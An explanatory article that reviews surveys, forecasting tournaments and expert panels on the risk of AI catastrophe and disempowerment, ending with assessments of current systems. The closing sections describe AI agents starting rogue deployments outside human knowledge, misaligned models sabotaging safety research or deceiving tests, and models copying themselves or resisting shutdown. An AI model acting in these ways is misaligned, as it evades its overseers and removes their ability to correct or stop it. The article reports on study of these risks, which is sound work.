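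Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in Grace's surveys of 2016 and 2022. But Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by another team that asked researchers from two of the same conferences about the same kind of outcome and got a median of 2%.

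### When they expected human-level AI

Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that science continues without major disruption. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. Another group, asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50% date of 2116. The two questions describe almost the same event, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers are 69 years apart. Respondents may have thought more about physical work when they imagined occupations, or about when employers would adopt the machines.

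A subtler change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

All these answers date from October 2023, and some already look outdated. Respondents thought AI would need about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those less than three years later, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Researchers would probably give earlier dates today, but it is less clear that they would give higher risk estimates. Between 2022 and 2023, the estimated date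 for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024, so newer figures should exist. AlexChalk (2025) asked for something more recent in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results would be out soon. They don't seem to have appeared by December 2026.

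### Who answered

About six in seven of the people Grace's team reached didn't take part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate the worry in the field. To limit this bias, the team offered everyone $50 and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

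People with a special interest in AI risk can't be the reason the median probability of extinction or disempowerment is as high as 5%. Grace's best evidence for this comes from a question about how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% chose the top answer, "a great deal". The median was still 5% among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", compared with 9% among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal".

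This check works less well for people who skipped the survey because they find the subject silly, since they may have given it little thought. The median is also quite sensitive to their missing answers. In the survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the median for the whole field would be below 5%. A difference that small is plausible, but it might lower the median only to 3% or 4%. Nonrespondents would have to be far more dismissive than respondents to bring it close to zero.

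Grace has a little evidence about why people declined. In 2024 her team let them explain, and 12 of the tens of thousands invited did. Two of the 12 said they wanted, among other things, to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, such as more attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones.

The team also used public information to compare respondents with a sample of non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspects as much. She told Scientific American that busy senior people tend to ignore such emails, as she had. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely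 bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, almost the same as in the whole sample. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with 20 or more years in their field. Researchers who had studied in Asia also replied less often, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, so their lower response rate would make the overall risk look smaller.

Mitchell also objected that the six venues don't include the main AI ethics conferences. Adding four venues in 2023 hardly changed the results, but none of the four specialises in ethics, so this doesn't answer her objection.

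### Were the questions leading?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He objected that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it. He said the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying any mechanism that could cause it.

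Dietterich's point about assuming human-level machines applies only to the broader question, which produced the lowest mean of the four, because the three extinction questions don't include that assumption. Grace adds that half the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Van Erven's criticism is harder to answer. The one version that named a mechanism, loss of control, produced higher answers, which suggests that estimates depend on what the question brings to mind. A survey that spelled out five mechanisms might produce different results.

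Some critics also distrust AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from backers of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so her team has had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. The funding is a good reason to check the methods, but critics would still need to show where it distorted the results.

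### Does 5% mean 5%?

People who rarely deal with small probabilities may write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

Grace thinks this probably isn't a big problem in her survey. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would most naturally enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also entered 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be odd if they all meant a tiny number. She also points out that researchers who have thought more about the subject, and so have probably dealt with other small probabilities, give slightly higher answers. Most respondents therefore probably did mean a risk well above one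 in a thousand, though this doesn't show that they could distinguish 5% from 2%. Many may have answered 5% just to mean that the risk was small but shouldn't be ignored.

The respondents are experts in building AI, but Grace acknowledges that they aren't experts in forecasting. Their answers about dates differ widely and depend on how the question is worded, so most of the answers must be far off. Dietterich doubts that many respondents analyzed the risks carefully, and he is probably right, since the median time to complete the survey was 16 minutes. Grace gives the usual reply that governments have to act on somebody's guesses, and adds that the results refute the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried.

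The average of many rough guesses can be accurate if some are too high and others too low, but averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. In an extreme example, Kauk put the main extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are largely repeating what people have written. Their agreement therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence.

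### What selection does

Estimates are much higher among people who attend meetings about existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

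A month later, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought. About 180 people came, and 89 completed a survey both before and after the talk. They chose among seven probability ranges instead of entering a number.

| Group | Date | Median | Mean | Difference from the main 2023 question |
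|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 5% | 16% | None |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 25% | 34% | Only until 2100 |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | 40–60% | about 50% | Companies proceed "largely unimpeded" |
| Harvard audience, after the talk | March 2026 | 60–80% | about 57% | Companies proceed "largely unimpeded" |

The groups were also surveyed at different times and asked different questions. AI improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026. Respondents to the Harvard question had to assume that nobody outside the companies would interfere much, which rules out most of the ways governments might prevent a disaster. The deadline in the safety leaders' question, by contrast, should have lowered their answers.

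Selection could still account for nearly all the difference between the researchers and the safety leaders. Based on the published figures, the more worried half of the 2023 respondents would have a median estimate between 19% and 24% and a mean between 27% and 32%, close to the safety leaders' 25% and 34%. This doesn't make the safety leaders wrong. People may enter the field because they are worried, but they may also become more worried by studying the arguments, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two. One critic of the summit survey pointed out that the organisers had partly chosen people who shared their outlook and had given them memos to read. The organisers replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

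Several of the safety leaders also distinguished extinction from disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

The Harvard study does separate the effect of who chose to attend from the effect of what they learned, at least over one evening. Before the talk, people who knew little gave roughly the same estimates as people who knew a lot, so everyone who chose to come was already worried. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk, a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 60% moved to a higher band and none moved to a lower one. Their average rose by 12 points, more than twice the researchers' median estimate of the entire risk. Of the ten who considered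 themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down.

Kestin and Soares take the newcomers' shift as a sign that public events can change how people see the risk. It also shows how easily newcomers' estimates change. Some of them may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. A talk by a good sceptic might have shifted their estimates just as far in the other direction.

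### Why the experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts for the reasons behind their views on AI risk rather than for a probability. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS conference authors, and 111 replied. Their opinions formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool that its users control, and tended to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Despite this split, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

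The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Overall, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the argument about power-seeking, or knew only the name. Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts better. That may help, but the link doesn't show that reading about AI safety makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. The most worried respondents, however, knew slightly less about standard machine learning methods.

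The sample has the same weakness as the others, and in one group it is severe. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, to which Field himself belonged. Their answers are still useful for locating the disagreement. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average ratings were:

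| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Existing methods can produce AI better at science than the best humans | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The three groups nearly agreed about self-preservation. Grace's respondents were more doubtful about a related idea. Of 11 traits that AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median researcher thought less likely than not. The three groups disagreed much more about the off switch, which the safety researchers firmly rejected as a reliable safeguard and the others were unsure about. Carlsmith's reviewers also differed enormously over whether people would correct a dangerous system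 in time. For researchers who think people could, even a system that tries to preserve itself needn't cause a catastrophe.

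## What forecasting panels expect

Half of the researchers in the 2023 survey finished it within 16 minutes. Members of forecasting panels may spend weeks on a set of questions, writing out their reasons and reading other people's, and some have a proven record of accurate predictions. Even so, their answers mostly haven't ended up closer together, which suggests that haste and inexperience aren't the only reasons for the wide range of answers in the surveys.

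### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI and the others in nuclear war, biology, climate or long-run risks in general. The participants forecast threats to humanity in four stages, mostly in teams. The institute rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

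On AI, Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute give these median answers from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dead within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
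| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction this century, and nearly six times for the smaller catastrophe. Dividing each group's 2100 figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe gives the rough chance each group saw of such a catastrophe killing nearly everyone, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. So they disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, and much less about whether that catastrophe would lead to extinction.

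The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, about twice their estimate for AI. But they put the chance of nuclear weapons causing extinction by then at 0.074%, only a fifth of their estimate for AI. Although they thought AI very unlikely to cause extinction, both they and the experts gave it the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for preventing existential risks.

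The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring". Participants also predicted what the superforecasters and experts would answer, and scored higher the closer they came. Those who did well at this gave lower estimates of risk. In the top-scoring fifth of each group, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts.

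That may not be a good reason to trust the low figures, because nobody knows whether skill at predicting colleagues carries over to predicting events decades away. Superforecasters scored higher because of how well they predicted one another, and they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The top-scoring fifth of the AI experts was only five people.

The institute had hoped that people with opposing views would persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

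Much of the argument was about the fourth and fifth premises. Sceptics pointed to people in remote places, as RAND's team later did, and said that killing them would take an AI a lot of effort for little gain. They added that an AI might look for resources in space rather than compete for those on Earth. Sceptics also expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Worried participants expected people to hand those systems over because AI would run them so much more efficiently. They added that an AI might need to succeed only once, and that several AIs could fight each other for resources and kill people as bystanders.

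Some participants blamed the format for the deadlock. Experts and superforecasters were tired after months of work by the time they exchanged views, and they had to argue in comment threads. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Among the experts, 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection may therefore have raised the experts' risk estimates, as it probably did at the summit of safety leaders.

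### How the forecasts have held up

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

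| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, they would do so by a factor of about 65. But one surprise, how fast language models improved, explains all four, so the fair factor is much smaller.

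Across the full set of questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Experts may simply expect a lot from new technology, which would also explain why their AI forecasts have been more accurate so far. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the present trend will continue.

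The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust, but accurate participants were about as likely as inaccurate ones to give a high risk of extinction. Nor do skilled forecasters always give low estimates of AI risk. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team with one of the strongest recent records, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. Their estimate doesn't directly contradict the 0.38%, because a takeover needn't kill everyone.

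The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress probably means that their estimate of extinction was too low, but their answers suggest that correcting it would not bring them all the way to the experts' view. After the tournament, the institute asked 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so a sixfold difference remained even when both groups assumed the same date.

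### A second attempt at agreement

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute, with a smaller group of 22 people and more intensive discussion. The worried side, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a permanent collapse, which the institute defined as world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which AI governs billions of comfortable people forever, so neither side's figure covers that kind of disempowerment.

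Participants each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried side. The two sides' views moved little closer together. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap.

They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Going by the participants' forecasts, learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

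An invented example shows why even a good crux narrows the disagreement so little. A worried forecaster puts the risk at 20%, but would move to 25% if a model passed such a test by 2030 and to 15% if none did, and thinks the two outcomes equally likely. A sceptic at 0.12% would move to 1% if a model passed. The gap between them would widen to 24 points if a model passed and narrow to about 15 if none did. With the worried forecaster's odds, the average gap falls only from 19.9 points to 19.5, because a pass would raise both estimates.

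The two sides were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the worried side 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Most of the sceptics evidently thought AI could be harmful but doubted that it would do something so extreme by 2100, partly because they generally expected the world to change slowly.

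### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

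In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. It had used the same threshold in 2022, but this time it asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. The table compares the median expert's answers with those of the 2022 experts.

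| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI experts in 2022, no assumption about progress | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than 12 for 2030. The 2022 experts' figures are close to those for rapid progress. Those experts were a different group, so the match may be a coincidence, but they may also have expected rapid progress.

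Both scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it can write a decent short story but not a novel. It rarely solves difficult problems in a new way, so nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from people. Under rapid progress, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. It outcompetes every software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer.

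When the institute published these scenarios in 2025, one critic complained that even the slow one assumed too much progress, but it has turned out to assume too little in mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. OpenAI published its solution to one in September 2026. AI could still be slow at other things, such as housework, but the 2% figure for 2100 assumes the slow scenario, which has already proved partly wrong.

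To turn the conditional forecasts into a single risk, a reader has to supply the chance of each scenario. Suppose slow progress has a 10% chance, rapid progress 40%, and something in between 50%, and that the middle case carries a 5% risk by 2100. The overall risk is then

0.1 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.5 × 5% = 6.7%.

The panel's own answers are hard to convert into probabilities for the scenarios. In an earlier wave, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description of 2030, and that 28% would choose "slow". The institute at first presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected its report after critics objected. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate should still answer 20% for "rapid" if he expects a fifth of the panel to choose it.

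Panel members on both sides agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected the accidents to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith's reviewers had the same disagreement about whether people would correct the problems.

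The experts also disagreed about what makes a catastrophe an AI catastrophe. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause at 15% by 2100, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in everything that a war or epidemic without it is hard to imagine. Others thought that nuclear war and disease would remain serious threats apart from AI. By the first way of counting, AI's share could grow even if the world became no more dangerous. But in the median forecasts, the risk from other causes is around five percentage points in both scenarios, so AI seems to add to the total risk instead of just taking over part of it.

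For a much smaller disaster, one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%. Superforecasters were far less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, but they are slightly more worried about this. Their scepticism therefore applies to the most severe outcomes rather than to AI accidents in general.

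If such a disaster happens by 2050, both groups think there is an even chance of it coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031. Multiplying these chances by the experts' probability of a disaster by 2050 gives about 31% by 2035 and 15% by 2031. So the panel expects the first disaster, which might prompt governments to act, fairly soon. But on the AI Futures Project's dates, AI may well have automated its own research by then.

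Governments might also act without waiting for a disaster. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters who expected a later date thought that companies' voluntary restraint would make a restriction unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it. Two days after the survey closed, the US government used an export-control order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count as a restriction on first release because Anthropic had already released the models, but it makes the panel's median date look late.

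Rapid progress could also weaken the institutions that have to correct mistakes. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. Panel members who expected more such cases pointed to cheaper surveillance, censorship and repression. This supports the argument that disempowerment could happen slowly, with people losing influence before any single disaster occurs.

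The panel's forecast of cybercrime losses will be easy to check. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of these losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Losses near the higher figure would support the panel's view that faster progress does more harm, at least for this already common kind of harm.

The panel also expects rapid progress to bring large benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes forecasts of a ten-year jump in life expectancy and more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate. The panel's 10% risk of catastrophe applies to the same scenario, so people who accept that number may still disagree about whether to slow down.

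All of these forecasts are much more uncertain than their medians suggest. Murphy and colleagues found that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half comes from individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The MIT finding that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone else's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds held between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three.

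Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The published probability of catastrophe is the average share of points that experts gave to the catastrophic level.

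An outcome could reach the top level in any of ten ways, so a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or an intangible harm such as total surveillance would each be enough. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some AI risks may already cause more damage than that every year.

One expert pointed out that an outcome could easily pass the financial test. If AI put a million software engineers who each earn $100,000 out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in total, which would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died and society as a whole was flourishing. At the other extreme, Saeri and colleagues note that permanent authoritarian rule might be as bad as 100 million deaths. The top level therefore covers anything from severe job losses in one profession to the end of humanity, and the experts didn't have to say which they meant.

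Three of the 24 risks correspond closely to premises of the argument about rushed and misaligned AI:

| Risk | What it covers | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | A race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users | about 17% | 9% |
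| Dangerous capabilities | AI with abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, which could do mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |

The experts expected pragmatic measures to cut the risk from competition by more than half, a larger proportion than for the other two risks. This suggests that they think a race is easier to fix than a misaligned model, although Saeri and colleagues warn that their design can't show why some risks fell further than others. The experts may also have had quite different measures in mind, because the survey didn't list any.

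In their written comments, two experts took opposing views of the race. One expected companies to release models they knew to be dangerous, as car and chemical firms had done with their products, and thought the pressure would be stronger in AI because the winner may take everything. The other thought developers could calm the race quite easily, since a disaster like Three Mile Island would hurt them all. For instance, they could set up a jointly owned insurer and use it to police each other and set minimum standards. Like a good outside auditor, the insurer could show each company that the others were being careful.

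Misalignment was one of the risks the experts disagreed on most, which Saeri and colleagues attributed to the lack of past cases. One expert predicted that by 2030 AI would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, long enough for a misaligned agent to carry out a sustained cyberattack on infrastructure. In November 2026, METR measured 27 hours at a 50% success rate, which suggests that AI may reach this level well before 2030. Another expert expected many narrow agents with slightly wrong goals, such as maximising profit or engagement, to cause a lot of moderate damage instead of one catastrophe. A third doubted that AI tools could form their own goals yet.

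The 24 figures cannot be added to give an overall probability. Eighteen risks at more than 10% and six at more than 5% come to over 210%, and no probability can exceed 100%. The categories overlap, so a single disaster may appear in several of them. For example, if a company under pressure from a rival releases a misaligned model that then cripples the banking system, that event would count under competitive dynamics, misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

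Treating the risks as independent would also be wrong, because if people handle one of them badly, they will probably handle others badly too. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance would equal that of the largest, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, so their panel's estimate of it could be almost anywhere between 21.5% and 100%.

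In the University of Queensland's announcement, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, describes at least a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. This is accurate, but the probability covers any of the three outcomes. A reader who remembers only the million deaths will think the experts made a far more frightening claim than they did.

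Even so, 21.5% by 2030 is very high, about 60 times what AI experts estimated in 2022 for a catastrophe by the same date. Much of the difference comes from the threshold, since the tournament required some 800 million deaths and the Delphi study could count a financial loss. The Delphi figures are also means, while the tournament's are medians.

The LEAP forecast makes a better comparison, because it has the same financial threshold and a lower threshold for deaths, at only 50. Its experts' answers imply a chance of about 15% by 2031, which is lower than the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Intangible harms and slow-building losses could explain some of the gap, since the LEAP question covered a single event. The choice of experts probably explains some of it too. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, but only 20% of them took part, and other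 participants volunteered. People who specialise in a particular danger also tend to worry about it more than most.

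## How risky the systems now in use are judged to be

Most of the panels' forecasts concern systems that nobody has built yet. With an existing system, assessors can test it, read records of its work and check what it is connected to. They usually pick a specific route to harm, such as a model secretly sabotaging its developer's safety research, and ask whether the system is able to do this, is inclined to, and would get the opportunity. The harm requires all three, so a model capable of emptying a bank's accounts is little threat if it never tries or if it runs on a computer with no connection to the bank.

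The simplest way to show that a system is safe is to show that it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, because then its aims don't matter. Once it is capable enough, assessors have to rely on its inclinations and the safeguards around it, which are harder to measure. During 2026, assessors could rely less and less on the argument that systems weren't capable enough.

### The *International AI Safety Report*

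*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Its full definition of loss of control, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

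In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The judgement rests on research published before December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By November 2026, METR had measured a time horizon of up to 27 hours, meaning that an agent could complete tasks that take a person that long about half the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for reliable success, but agents had clearly improved a great deal.

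Bengio and colleagues judge opportunity by how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot has few ways to copy itself, but an agent that can rent computing power has more. They warn that companies may skimp on safeguards that take time or money, the same pressure as in the race models.

Several people who disagree sharply about the future worked on the report. Tom Davidson, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Sayash Kapoor were in the writing group, and Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers. The text doesn't necessarily represent any one person's views, but it suggests that the dispute is less about present systems than about future ones. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could stall, continue or accelerate dramatically. They also find too little evidence to tell whether today's capabilities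 and tendencies would lead to a loss of control, and say it is hard to determine what level of capability should trigger mandatory precautions.

Researchers have since tried to make the risk easier to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, updated in August, lists work on early signs of losing control, such as AI systems that copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software they run in. It adds that people could lose control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system.

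### METR's test for rogue agents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines a smaller danger, whether AI companies' most capable internal models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to these models and to private information about how they used and monitored them.

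METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. This is compatible with Bengio and colleagues' judgement, since a company that can still find and stop the agents hasn't lost control as they define it. But it is less reassuring, because it depends on the agents being unable to survive a determined effort to remove them, and METR expected that to change substantially within months.

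### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic has published the most detailed assessments of its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic kept almost the same wording in its February 2026 *Risk Report*, which rates four threats and uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

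Anthropic published a second report on 14 August. Two commentaries, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* and a security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), give the new ratings.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI research that AI itself automates | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
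| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Sabotage here mostly means making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic prioritizes cases that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%.

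The February rating for sabotage covered Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic argued that similar earlier models had shown no dangerous goals and that its tests found none in this one. It also relied heavily on the model's limitations, arguing that it wasn't good enough at deception to have fooled those tests and that it was poor at long tasks and at reasoning it didn't write down.

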